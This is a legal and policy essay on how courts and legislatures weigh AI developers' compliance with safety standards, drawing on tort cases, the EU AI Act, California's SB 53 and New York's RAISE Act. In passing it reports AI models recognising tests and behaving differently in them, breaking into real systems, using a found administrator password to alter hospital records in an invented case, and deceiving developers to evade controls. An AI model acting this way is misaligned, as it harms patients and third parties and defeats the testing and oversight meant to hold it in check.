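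Like Volkswagen's diesel cars, frontier AI models can't be relied on to behave the same way in tests as in ordinary use, since some produce output during a test stating that they are being tested. But Volkswagen had to install software to recognise the test, which investigators could find and prosecutors could use to charge those responsible. A model may learn to recognise tests without anyone at the company intending it, so the threat of prosecution would do less to prevent it. The remedy that worked for diesel cars, measuring the same thing in the laboratory and on the road, can also be applied to AI models. A developer could count how often its model oversteps in tests and in ordinary use, then publish both figures. Privacy would limit what outsiders could check, and oversteps are harder to define than nitrogen oxide emissions.

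AI testing is only partly independent of developers. The UK AI Security Institute is a public body and runs its own tests, but developers do not need its certification to release a model. Outside reviewers such as METR need the company's agreement, as will the auditors under the White House accord. The 737 MAX case suggests that a formally independent regulator would not be enough. The FAA could have refused to certify the plane, but it lacked the knowledge to see why it should. This problem is probably worse for AI, because few people outside the leading companies have worked on models as large as theirs. It can be acceptable for companies to do some of the testing, since even IIHS bases some ratings on carmakers' own test data, which it verifies.

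AI developers update their tests much faster than the British government revised its fire guidance. Anthropic added new hacking exercises within months of its incidents. But it decides for itself what to add, whereas IIHS chose the small-overlap test by studying the crashes that still killed people in good-rated cars. The ways cars crash also change little over the decades. A new AI model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked, or a customer may connect an old model to a pharmacy database, and testers would not have learned to check for either from past accidents. Small updates need particular care, because MCAS became dangerous through changes that Boeing's safety assessments did not keep up with.

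The comparison is weakest when it comes to counting outcomes. No public census records the harm that AI models do, which model did it or how much each model was used. Even a perfect census would contain too few serious accidents to compare models reliably. Suppose that models meeting a certain standard cause 12% fewer deaths than an equal number of models that do not, the difference that Teoh and Monfort found between good and poor cars. Researchers would need roughly 1,900 deaths in total to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this difference from chance at the usual level of statistical confidence. If the standard halved the death rate, they would still need about 75. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed only a handful of serious incidents in 2026, and none is known to have killed anyone.

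IIHS could use 14 years of crashes because cars stay on the road that long, and its small-overlap rating for the BMW applied to four model years. Developers often replace an AI model within months, which leaves less time to build up a similar record. The catastrophes that safety frameworks mainly address, such as an engineered pandemic, may leave no record to learn from until it is too late. Even 60 releases of powerful models without a catastrophe would be consistent with a risk of nearly 5% per release.

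Unlike carmakers, AI developers can easily replay a situation thousands of times, and their logs record minor oversteps that harm nobody and are far more common than disasters. These replays and logs could supply the large samples that accidents are too rare to yield. But crash researchers could check whether the injuries they measured on dummies matched deaths on the road, whereas nobody has yet shown that a model that seldom makes unauthorized use of passwords it finds is also less likely to cause a catastrophe.

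## Court decisions on defendants who met the standard

A judge or jury has to decide a case about one product without waiting for the accident statistics that crash researchers use. The defendant can often prove that it met its industry's standards. American courts have heard this argument for nearly a century and have seldom treated it as a complete defence.

### Tugboats without radios

The classic negligence case is The T.J. Hooper, which a federal appeals court decided in 1932. Tugboat crews had missed weather reports warning of a storm because their boats had no radio receivers. Only some tugs carried radios at the time, and some earlier decisions had let an industry's custom settle how much care was enough. Hurwitz and Lu recount in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (2026) that Judge Learned Hand still held the owners negligent. Hand wrote that a whole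 industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

Custom still counts as evidence, because what most people in a trade do is usually reasonable. Hurwitz and Lu attribute much of its value to the experience behind it. People who have worked with the same equipment for decades have learned from many accidents, and their habits reflect those lessons. AI developers have had little time to learn this way, so their shared habits deserve less weight than those of bridge engineers, for example.

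Courts similarly tend to treat statutes as a minimum. Under section 288C of the Second Restatement of Torts, a defendant who complied with a statute or regulation can still be found negligent. The Restatements are summaries of the common law published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, and state courts may adopt or reject them. Violating a safety statute can itself establish carelessness, under a doctrine called negligence per se, if the legislature meant to protect people like the victim from the kind of harm that occurred. A law requiring headlights at night is a common example of such a statute.

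Even when a defendant has broken a rule, the breach must be connected to the harm. In Brown v. Shyne, a New York case from 1926, a patient sued a doctor who had been practising without a licence. The appeal court would not let the jury infer careless treatment from the missing licence alone. A developer that published a safety report two weeks late could make a similar argument if the report had no bearing on the accident.

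Breaking a published commitment is normally less likely to count as negligence per se than breaking a statute, because no legislature wrote the commitment. In Saunders v. Consumers Energy, a 2022 maritime case, the court treated industry standards and the company's own standards as evidence of whether the company had been careful, but it counted the company's failure to follow a government permit towards negligence per se.

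Complying can still help a defendant a great deal. Judges often tell juries that compliance is meaningful evidence of care. If a company met the relevant standards, courts also generally refuse to award punitive damages, which punish a defendant on top of compensating the victim. Ramakrishnan points out that a company's lawyers can therefore tell its executives that following or exceeding the best practices for testing will offer some protection in court, which they could not do if liability did not depend on care.

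### A scaffold that met the standard

In a product liability case, the jury judges the product, so it is less obvious why the maker's compliance should matter. Under Section 4 of the Third Restatement on products liability, which covers claims about defective designs and inadequate warnings, a product that violates an applicable safety statute or regulation is defective with respect to the risks the rule was meant to reduce. If the product complies, the court may consider that in deciding whether it is defective with respect to those risks, but compliance does not rule out a defect. A developer that obeyed a regulation on biological weapons therefore could not use this section to defend its model's handling of a database. The section also covers only statutes and regulations, not a company's own framework.

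Pennsylvania has not adopted the Third Restatement, and its courts have kept compliance evidence out of design cases altogether. In the leading example, Michael Sullivan was seriously injured when he fell through a six-foot mobile scaffold. Two spring-loaded pins held the platform in place, and Sullivan argued that a worker could accidentally turn them off the platform. An expert for the manufacturer, Werner, was ready to testify that the design met federal workplace rules and a voluntary industry standard, and that most manufacturers used the design. The trial judge excluded any evidence about the standards.

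The jurors asked whether the federal workplace safety agency inspects every product on the market, and the judge told them not to consider the agency in any way. When they asked to examine a scaffold, the defence lawyers first covered its certification stickers. The jury found the design defective and awarded $2.5 million.

The Pennsylvania Supreme Court upheld the verdict in *Sullivan v. Werner Company* in December 2023. Mundy (2023) wrote the lead opinion for three of the six justices. They reasoned that "compliance evidence does not prove any characteristic of the product" and draws attention to the manufacturer's conduct instead. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2024), they relied on Lewis, an older Pennsylvania decision they considered still valid. One reason for the rule in Lewis is that a whole industry can share a defective design. Hand made much the same point about tugboats.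 Sullivan had dropped his negligence claim during the trial, so the jury did not have to decide whether Werner had been careful.

The quoted reason is right about some standards and wrong about others. Meeting a standard for staff training and record-keeping proves nothing about the pins. But if a standard requires the platform to stay in place after a thousand knocks, passing is evidence about the scaffold itself. AI commitments vary in the same way. Mundy's objection applies to an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covers how a company manages its work, whereas a measured rate of oversteps on database tasks would be evidence about the model.

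In a separate opinion in *Sullivan v. Werner Company*, Donohue (2023) supplied the fourth vote on narrower grounds. Werner had not put the text of the standards into the record. The judge therefore could not tell what the drafters had considered, whether Werner or an outsider had certified the scaffold, or whether the industry standard simply approved the designs that manufacturers already used, in which case compliance would show only that Werner had done what its competitors did.

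Donohue used a ladder standard from another case to show why these details matter. An institute of ladder manufacturers and suppliers had paid for the standard. Manufacturers, users and other interested parties were each limited as a group to a third of the committee's seats, which is a safeguard. But each manufacturer then tested its own ladders on an "honor system". A jury told only that a ladder complied would not know any of this.

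Todd (2023), in a dissent in *Sullivan v. Werner Company*, makes the best case for letting juries hear evidence that a product complied with safety standards. Todd argues that a product's design results from its maker's choices, so the two are hard to judge separately. Standards can also help a jury decide whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost. Todd also considers the lead opinion's rule excluding this evidence unfair, because Pennsylvania lets plaintiffs use a violation of a standard to show that a product was defective. Citing a brief from an outside group, Todd reports that 44 states admit evidence of compliance with mandatory standards, 46 admit it for voluntary standards, and only Montana agrees with the lead opinion.

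The complaint about unfairness is only partly convincing. As with the easy commitment described earlier, a violation can reveal much more than compliance does, so a court could reasonably give it more weight. That justifies giving compliance little weight, but Pennsylvania's rule gives it none. Donohue's questions suggest a better approach, which is to admit the evidence if the defendant can show what the standard measured and who checked. The jury in Sullivan was evidently thinking about government inspections anyway, and explaining the standard might have misled it less than leaving the standard out did.

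Lawyers are unsure how broadly the decision applies because only three justices joined the lead opinion. Faegre Drinker's *Pennsylvania Stays in a Minority of Two States* says the decision appears to support excluding evidence of compliance when the plaintiff argues, as Sullivan did, that a design's risks outweigh its benefits.

Other courts have taken a middle course. In Kim v. Toyota (2018), the California Supreme Court allowed evidence of industry custom in a design case only for limited purposes, such as showing whether an alternative design was feasible and what it would have cost. The manufacturer could not use this evidence to argue that it had been careful and so should not be liable. In Covell v. Bell Sports (2011), a federal appeals court allowed evidence that a bicycle helmet met a federal regulation setting "minimum performance criteria". The regulation covered how helmets perform,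 so meeting it was at least evidence about the helmet.

The limit in Kim would matter for AI. Suppose three developers had tried blocking their models from using any password the models found, and the models then failed at half of their ordinary office tasks. A fourth developer could offer this as evidence that a safer design would have made its model less useful, but it could not argue that its model must be acceptable because no other developer's model had the block.

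### A survey of 107 cases

To learn how courts use standards in practice, Hurwitz and Lu searched Westlaw, a legal database, for phrases such as "industry standard" near "liability". They read the results and kept the 107 cases that discussed standards substantially, which covered products from ladders to cars. They conclude that "compliance is almost never conclusive; noncompliance is rarely sufficient by itself". The main exceptions come from statutes that give compliance a fixed effect and from federal laws that displace state claims.

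ChatGPT wrote the first draft of the parts of the article that report the cases and apply them to AI. Hurwitz gave it outlines and the case material, asked it to look for further patterns, and revised the draft. At one stage, ChatGPT was told that at least one citation was wrong and asked to find an example. The published article still contains at least one error, a footnote that treats two unrelated cases as one, so lawyers should check its citations before relying on them. The main conclusion is more reliable because it agrees with both Restatements.

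A more serious limitation is that the sample contains only reported decisions. It leaves out people who never sued because the manufacturer's compliance made their case look hopeless, and cases that settled for the same reason. Compliance may therefore be more useful to defendants than the survey suggests. Hurwitz and Lu do not count how many of the 107 cases went each way, and they describe the sample as too small for econometric analysis.

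The cases suggest that compliance often carries the most weight when the plaintiff has no concrete alternative design or little other evidence that the product was dangerous. Plaintiffs who overcame a compliance defence often did so by showing that the standard was inadequate or did not address the hazard that injured them. A developer's compliance might therefore decide a case brought by a family with no expert, but count for little if the family had the company's internal emails.

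Hurwitz and Lu turn their findings into a checklist of questions for courts, including what the party wants the standard to prove, where the standard came from, whether it applies to this defendant and this risk, and when it appeared.

The purpose matters because the same standard may be evidence that a company was careful, that a precaution was possible or that an advertisement was false. In Herrera v. Sherrill (2023), the court let experts testify that a company had promoted its product as meeting a standard without testing whether it did. An AI developer that advertised a safety test it had not run could face the same kind of evidence, even if its model would have passed.

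Whether a standard applies often depends on who has to follow it. In a 2005 case, a court would not let an expert use federal workplace rules against a manufacturer, because those rules bind employers. In another case, the defendant offered an industry standard for hammers as evidence that a worker had misused one. The court excluded it because jurors might have thought the standard bound the worker. This problem will be frequent with AI, since one company may develop a model, another may build a product on it, and a hospital may use that product. A standard written for one of them may be little evidence of what the others should have done.

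### Standards that came later

Safety standards are often published after the accident that a court is considering. In Fillingane v. Siemens (2002), a party cited a 1975 engineering standard as evidence of what the industry widely knew in 1974. The Mississippi Supreme Court held that the standard alone could not prove this. The people who wrote it may have known about the danger in 1974 even if the rest of the industry did not.

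In Sappington v. Skyjack (2008), however, a federal appeals court let a plaintiff use a later standard as evidence that a safer design had been feasible when the defendant made its product. The decisions are compatible because a standard published in 1975 may be good evidence of what people could have built in 1974, even if it is poor evidence of what they knew then.

Anthropic added a new kind of hacking exercise to its pre-release tests after its models broke into real systems. In a lawsuit over a model that another developer released in early 2026, a plaintiff could argue that the developer could have run such an exercise months before Anthropic did, since it needed no new invention. Anthropic's decision to add the exercise would not prove that the other developer had known it was necessary. If the model had been released in December 2026, the developer could hardly claim that nobody knew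 of the need, because Anthropic had published its account of the incidents by September.

Developers also change their models after release. If a company fixes a fault a week after an accident, the victim will argue that it could have done so earlier, and the company will respond that courts should not penalise it for making repairs. Court rules limit the use of later repairs as evidence, partly for this reason, but Hurwitz and Lu expect AI to make such disputes routine.

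### A company's own rules, and the exception for doctors

Courts have more reason to trust a standard when people with different interests helped to write it. In Bhoodai v. Employers Assurance (2022), the court treated the way the International Organization for Standardization develops its standards as a reason to trust them. A company's internal policy doesn't go through such a process, and the company can amend it at will, so following it is weaker evidence that the company did enough. But manufacturers can dominate a standards committee too, so the difference is one of degree. In Fayerweather v. Menard (2003), there were doubts in the record about whether the committee behind a voluntary standard had represented a broad range of interests.

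A company's internal policy can be better evidence against it than for it. If a company breaks its own rule in a way that increases danger, a court may treat this as evidence of negligence. The rule shows that the company had thought of the precaution and considered it practical, which are often the hardest things for a plaintiff to prove. Unfortunately, this gives companies another reason to keep their wording loose. A developer that promises to block 99.5% of dangerous requests but blocks 98% gives a plaintiff more useful evidence than one that promises "appropriate" filters and blocks 90%.

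A company's voluntary promise can create a legal duty. Courts usually require more than the promise itself, such as proof that someone relied on it or that the company's conduct increased the risk. In litigation over Syngenta's genetically modified corn, a federal court in Kansas rejected the argument that the company owed a duty because it had undertaken to follow an industry policy. The plaintiffs had suffered purely economic losses.

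A developer might promise that its model will never use a password its customer has not supplied. If a hospital relied on that promise and switched off its own monitoring, patients' families could plausibly argue that the developer had taken on a duty. The argument would be much weaker if the hospital had never read the promise. A general statement that the developer follows best practices would probably not be enough.

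Medicine is the main exception. In a malpractice case, professional custom largely defines the standard of care. A court asks whether the doctor showed the skill that members of the profession in good standing ordinarily have and use, and it normally relies on other doctors to explain what that skill is. A surgeon who did what competent surgeons do therefore has a much better defence than the tugboat owners had.

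This deference makes sense partly because jurors cannot easily judge how to perform an operation, and partly because a careless doctor can lose the licence to practise. AI development methods are at least as hard for a jury to follow, but nobody needs a licence to train a model, and no professional body can ban a reckless engineer. Hurwitz and Lu think that courts may therefore be less willing to presume that whatever AI companies do is reasonable.

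### The hospital case in court

If the families of the two patients who died in the invented case sue for negligence, the developer will offer its framework as evidence of reasonable care, along with the logs of its two tests, on biological weapons and on breaking into well-defended networks. A court would probably admit them. But the developer wrote the framework itself, and neither test covered using a password that had been left exposed. The network test comes closer, but a model that can't defeat strong security may still be willing to use a password it finds. The framework was in force when the developer released the model, which helps its defense. From the logs, the company appears to have been orderly and to have done what it said, which is mild evidence of care.

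That evidence would not protect the developer if two engineers testified that they had seen the problem before release and could have fixed it in a week. Under Hand's reasoning about the tugboats, this would be true even if no other developer had taken the precaution. The developer would have a much better defence if nobody had ever seen such behaviour, but that defence would rest mainly on what was foreseeable, and the completed tests would add little.

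If the developer had instead skipped the biological-weapons test, it would have broken its promise, but Brown v. Shyne suggests that the families would gain little from proving this, because the skipped test was unrelated to the deaths. Skipping the network test might hurt the developer more if the families could show that the test would have revealed the model's tendency to seek out passwords.

For a design-defect claim, the families would first have to persuade the court that the model is a product rather than a service, which is an open question. They could then argue that its risks outweighed the burden of making it safer. The engineers could still help by testifying that a fix was available and cheap, but the families would not have to show that the developer knew about the fault.

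Under Mundy's approach, a Pennsylvania jury deciding this claim would not hear that the developer had met its framework. A court following Kim might admit evidence about other developers' models to show what a safer design would have cost. Even the most permissive court would have to consider that the two tests show almost nothing about how this model handles permissions.

A safety standard published a year after the deaths might require models to ignore passwords they have not been given. Under Sappington, the families could use the standard to argue that such a design had been feasible, but under Fillingane they could not rely on it alone to prove that the industry had recognised the danger before the model's release.

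### When a model behaves like a wrongdoer

To get a negligence claim to a jury, a plaintiff normally has to produce some evidence that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. In an AI case this will often require an expert, and Ramakrishnan warns that suitable experts may be hard to find. Many have worked for the leading developers, and some may still own shares in those companies. Others need the developers' cooperation to study the models.

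Ramakrishnan therefore proposes that a clear malfunction should be enough by itself for the case to go to a jury. The jury could then find for the plaintiff without further evidence of carelessness. The plaintiff would still have to prove that the malfunction caused the injury.

A court could find that a model malfunctions if it acts much as a person would and does something that would be a serious, harmful crime or intentional wrong if a person did it. The court could also, or instead, find that a model malfunctions if it violates a clear expectation of safety held by its user or by other people. This second definition resembles the European test, which is based on the safety people may legitimately demand.

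The proposal extends an old rule called res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". If a surgeon leaves a sponge inside a patient, a jury may infer that somebody was careless, because this rarely happens otherwise. Many states already have a similar rule in product liability for products that plainly fail. Ramakrishnan argues that the inference is also sound for AI. If a model does something outrageous, its developer probably either missed a serious risk that some precaution would have revealed, or released the model despite knowing about the risk.

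A careful developer could object that its model might misbehave anyway, since nobody yet knows how to make a model behave perfectly. This objection is stronger when care makes less difference to how often models malfunction. Suppose that 80% of developers are careful, and that careless developers' models malfunction ten times as often. After a malfunction, the chance that the developer was careful falls to about 29%, so it is fair to infer carelessness. But if careless developers' models malfunction only twice as often, that chance is about 67%, and a jury that inferred carelessness from the malfunction alone would be wrong about two times in three.

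Nobody has measured this ratio, but developers seem to have considerable influence over severe misbehaviour. In simulations, later Claude models attacked outsiders far less often than Mythos 5 did, though they also recognised the tests more often. Anthropic thinks its training choices probably contributed to Mythos 5's behaviour. The inference is weaker for a model that oversteps once in ten million tasks, because with enough use even the most careful developer's model will eventually do that, and somebody may be hurt.

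Ramakrishnan mainly answers the objection by arguing that the developer could still defend itself. In the milder version of the proposal, the jury may infer carelessness but does not have to. In a stronger version, the jury must find for the plaintiff unless the developer shows that it was probably careful. A developer that tested thoroughly for the behaviour in question could win under either version, though any gap in the evidence would count against it under the stronger one.

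The developer could still be liable even if current science could not have prevented the malfunction. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has argued that negligence law cannot impose liability in such cases, because the developer took every reasonable precaution. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a substantial risk of unpredictable harm can itself be careless. This seems right for a model that controls medical records without supervision, but it is less convincing for one that drafts letters for a person to check, where the remaining risk may be well worth taking.

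Keeping a real defence for careful developers also matters for safety, as one of Ramakrishnan's own examples shows. A developer worth $5 billion could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and leaves a 1% chance of catastrophe, while an advanced one costs $50 million and leaves a 0.5% chance. The advanced programme would spare society $1 billion of expected harm for an extra $40 million.

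But the developer can lose no more than the $5 billion it has. If it is liable no matter how careful it was, the basic programme has an expected cost of $60 million, which is the $10 million price plus a 1% chance of losing the full $5 billion. The advanced programme has an expected cost of $75 million, so the developer will choose the basic one. If the advanced programme instead protects the developer completely from liability, its expected cost falls to $50 million and it becomes the better choice.

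Under the malfunction rule, and assuming that a developer with the basic programme always loses, the advanced programme is worth buying only if juries clear developers that adopt it more than 60% of the time. Ramakrishnan expects a developer to keep a "meaningful (albeit small)" chance of escaping liability after such a disaster, but a small chance would not be enough in this example. The objection about careful developers is therefore strong if juries are likely to treat a terrible outcome as proof of carelessness, whatever the judge tells them.

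Another drawback of the proposal is that plaintiffs who can win without investigating the developer have less reason to investigate, so the public may learn less about what went wrong. Ramakrishnan accepts this but considers it unfair to make someone with a strong claim pay for an investigation that mainly benefits others. Many plaintiffs would investigate anyway, since evidence of serious wrongdoing can lead to punitive damages.

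On balance, the milder version seems reasonable for conduct as blatant as theft or sabotage. It leaves the developer, which has the test results and internal messages, to explain what it did to prevent the harm. The case for it is weaker when a model makes a rare mistake of a kind that careful developers cannot yet avoid.

In the hospital case, the families could get their case to a jury by proving what the model did and that it caused the deaths. A person who used an administrator's password to change records without permission might well have committed a crime, and patients clearly expect software not to act that way. The developer would then want to show that it had looked for such behaviour before release, found little of it and limited what the model could do in a pharmacy. Its framework would help little, because the framework required none of these steps.

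## Laws that give compliance a fixed effect

American courts mostly decide case by case how much weight to give a defendant's compliance. A legislature can set that weight in advance by making compliance defeat a claim or make it harder to prove. The three American states with frontier AI laws have so far left victims' claims unchanged.

### When federal law displaces a claim

Compliance has its strongest effect through pre-emption. Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, and most negligence and product liability law is state law. A manufacturer that followed a federal rule can therefore sometimes argue that the rule overrides the state law behind the victim's claim. If the court agrees, the claim fails no matter how dangerous the product was.

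The driver in Geier v. American Honda (2000) hit a tree in a 1987 Honda that had seat belts but no airbag, and argued that Honda should have fitted one. The federal rule required airbags or other automatic protection in only some of that year's cars. The Supreme Court rejected the claim by five votes to four, because a verdict that every car needed an airbag would have undone the Department of Transportation's deliberate choice to phase in a mix of devices.

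The federal statute even contained a savings clause, under which meeting a federal standard did not exempt anyone from common-law liability. The majority held that the clause preserved ordinary claims but not those that obstructed the regulator's purpose.

The regulator's reasons therefore matter a great deal. In Williamson v. Mazda (2011), the rule let carmakers choose between a lap belt and a lap-and-shoulder belt for some rear seats. The department had left the choice open mainly because of cost and had no safety reason for wanting a mix of belts, so the Court allowed a claim that Mazda had chosen badly.

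Riegel v. Medtronic (2008) concerned a catheter that burst inside a patient's artery. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved that device after a full review. Congress had barred states from imposing medical device requirements that differ from or add to the federal ones, and the Court held that the duties in negligence and product liability law count as requirements. The patient could therefore have sued only for conduct that also broke the federal rules.

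Twelve years earlier, in Medtronic v. Lohr, the Court had allowed claims over a pacemaker that the FDA had cleared only because it resembled a device already on sale. The FDA spent an average of about 1,200 hours on a full review and about 20 on a check for resemblance. Medtronic made both devices, but the Court blocked claims only over the one that had gone through a full review.

But full approval does not always protect a company. In Wyeth v. Levine (2009), a musician lost an arm after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug by a risky method. The FDA had approved the drug's label, which warned of the danger but did not forbid the method. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the manufacturer because it could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA and had no clear evidence that the agency would have objected.

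AI developers are closer to Wyeth's position than to Medtronic's in Riegel. No federal agency has to approve a model before release, and a developer can usually add a safeguard without asking anyone. If a federal agency had tested a developer's models, the developer could not argue from the testing alone that the agency had chosen the safeguards. The developer would need a federal law that displaced state claims, or at least a federal decision on the precaution in dispute.

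### Presumptions in Texas and Michigan

Texas gives compliance a weaker but still substantial effect. Under a 2003 statute, courts presume that a manufacturer is not liable for a product's design if the product met the mandatory federal safety standards that applied to it and governed the risk that allegedly caused the harm. An injured person can rebut the presumption by proving either that the standards were inadequate to protect the public from unreasonable risks or that the manufacturer withheld or misrepresented information that mattered to the government's judgment of the standards.

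The requirement about the risk can keep the presumption from applying. In Kia Motors v. Ruiz (2014), an airbag had failed to open, and the family blamed faulty wiring. Kia relied on a federal crash-protection standard, which the car had met in tests. The Texas Supreme Court held that the presumption did not apply because the standard did not govern the risk that the wiring would fail.

In Toyota v. Reavis (2021), the standard did cover the risk. The front seats of a Lexus collapsed backwards in a rear-end collision and badly injured two children behind them. The seats met the federal strength standard, which dated from the 1960s and tested a seat by pulling on it slowly, without a crash or an occupant. A Dallas appeals court ruled that the family had offered enough evidence for the jury to find the standard inadequate.

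Much of the evidence that a standard is too weak is also evidence that a product is dangerous. A family with a good expert may therefore need little more to rebut the presumption than it would need to win where no presumption applies. A family that cannot afford an expert is more likely to lose because of the presumption, even if its complaint is sound.

A developer's own framework, an ISO certificate and the White House accord would not trigger the Texas presumption, because none of them is a mandatory federal standard. Even if a federal agency made tests for biological weapons mandatory, passing them would not help the developer in the hospital case, for the same reason that the crash standard did not help Kia.

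Michigan went much further for medicines. From 1996, a drug company was not liable if the FDA had approved the drug and the company had kept to the approved formula and label. The main exception applied when the company had deceived or bribed the FDA. In Taylor v. SmithKline Beecham (2003), people who had taken diet drugs argued that the legislature had unlawfully handed its power to a federal agency. The Michigan Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that the FDA made its decisions for its own purposes and the legislature had merely attached a consequence to them.

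A federal appeals court narrowed the exception for fraud in Garcia v. Wyeth-Ayerst (2004), holding that a patient could use it only if the federal government itself had found the fraud. A patient with strong evidence of deception could therefore lose because the FDA had not investigated. Michigan repealed the defence in 2023, and the repeal took effect in early 2024.

This rule suited Ausness's argument for a strong compliance defence better than any AI proposal does, since the FDA, a specialist agency, had reviewed each product. But it was more rigid than the defence Ausness wanted, because patients could not argue that the FDA's standard was outdated or too weak. A similar rule for AI would need to let people challenge the standard itself, particularly if developers supplied most of the evidence behind it.

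### What signing the European code earns

Under Article 40 of the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a developer that follows a harmonised standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This presumption of conformity is one of two effects that the Act gives compliance. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, and it has this effect once the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Regulators can still find a breach, and a member state can formally object that the standard is not good enough.

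Developers of general-purpose models can also rely on the Code of Practice, drawn up under Article 56, to demonstrate compliance with Articles 53 and 55 until a harmonised standard is available. Article 53 sets duties for all such developers, including technical documentation and a copyright policy. Article 55 adds duties for the most capable models, such as testing them and reducing serious risks. Under both articles, only compliance with the standard gives a developer a presumption of conformity.

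Signing the code will not provide a "presumption of conformity with the AI Act", according to the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, as quoted by the business news site PYMNTS. A reader could easily infer such a presumption from the Commission's page about the code, where the Commission says that signatories "can show they comply with the AI Act by adhering to the code", with less paperwork and more legal certainty than by other methods.

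Signing the code brings some advantages. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the code, and will trust them more because they are open about their methods. The guidelines add that the Commission may count a company's commitments in its favour when setting a fine. A company that opts out of a chapter loses the benefits of signing for the duties in that chapter. Meta refused to sign the code, so it must show by other means that it complies.

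In practice, the code gives developers an accepted way to prove compliance, but the Commission will check whether signatories adhere to it and can still conclude that a signatory broke the act. The difference from a presumption may seem small if regulators rarely look beyond the code. It would matter most after a serious incident, when the Commission could ask whether the risk criteria that a signatory had proposed for itself were good enough.

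For general-purpose models, the code has had to fill the role that the act expects standards to fill later. The Commission's original request to the European standards bodies, in 2023, covered high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but not general-purpose models. The bodies missed their 2025 deadline even for the high-risk standards.

SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* gives August 2, 2025 as the start of the duties and August 2, 2026 as the start of enforcement. The Commission can now fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the limit would be €600 million. A developer can avoid such a fine and still lose a civil case, because EU product liability law separately requires products to provide the safety that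 people are entitled to expect.

### California and New York give frameworks legal force

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires "large frontier developers" to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework, which was previously voluntary. The law applies mainly to these developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations.

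The framework must describe how the company deals with ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, outside assessment, security and the risks of using models internally. But the legislature set no thresholds and no maximum level of risk, so companies still set their own thresholds. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

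The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and about whether a large developer has followed its framework. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a company states publicly that its research has not yet doubled in speed, when its private estimate is just below double. The statement is true, so the dispute would be about whether it was misleading, and the company could point to the exemption.

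The penalties are small for companies of this size. Each violation can carry a fine of up to $1 million, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version allowed $10 million and had no good-faith exemption. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $9.6 million a week. If a promised test would delay a major release by a few weeks, the fine alone might not persuade the company to run it.

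Liability to victims therefore still matters, and SB 53 leaves it in place. The act's duties add to those in other laws and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". A developer that fully followed its framework can still face a negligence or product liability claim. The act does not specify how much weight courts should give a developer's compliance, so they would apply the ordinary rule that compliance is evidence of care but not conclusive proof of it.

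The legislature's findings give developers weak support. They describe publishing and using a framework as an industry best practice, so a company could argue that it did what the legislature considered best. But that finding concerns having a framework, not how demanding it is. Another finding is that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", in proportion to the foreseeable risks, so the legislature evidently did not think that publication would be enough.

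SB 53 may have changed the effect of a breach more than the effect of compliance. A large developer that breaks its framework now also breaks a statute, whereas breaking a company policy used to be evidence of carelessness at most. Victims could therefore try to argue negligence per se, though no court has yet settled whether that doctrine covers a framework the defendant wrote.

The doctrine would probably not help the families in the hospital case, because it covers only the kind of harm that a statute was meant to prevent. The framework duty concerns catastrophic risks, which the act defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Two patients died in the hospital case, far fewer than 50. The developer might still have to report the incident to the state within 15 days, because the act's reporting duty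 covers a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. But the act does not define "loss of control", so the developer could dispute that the reporting duty applies.

An attack that injures nobody may not have to be reported. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents did not clearly fit any of the act's categories, most of which require injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

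In August 2026, a month after disclosing that attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to make developers monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and meet stricter security rules. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could make it harder for new companies to compete with established ones, but that the protections might also be necessary.

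The cost to competitors is a reason to limit a monitoring duty to large developers, as SB 53 already does for frameworks. Legally required monitoring would also make compliance more informative, because a developer could no longer leave monitoring out of its framework and still comply.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, but they must describe their methods "in detail". They must report a serious incident within 72 hours, and each violation after the first can cost up to $3 million. The act preserves other legal claims in nearly the same words as California's. It also expressly creates no right for private people to sue over a violation, an issue SB 53 does not address.

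New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and a new state office can make rules under it, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). If that office writes detailed requirements, a company's compliance with them could be much better evidence of care than compliance with a framework it wrote itself.

### The Illinois shield

Illinois legislators considered giving compliance a much stronger legal effect. In February 2026, state senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*. Under the bill, a developer that met certain conditions would not have been liable for "critical harms". The bill defined these as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from conduct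 by a model acting on its own that would be a crime if a person did it.

To qualify, the developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report summarising its tests. It also must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The protocol had to summarise the developer's thresholds and the actions it "may take" if they were reached, but the bill required no particular threshold or action.

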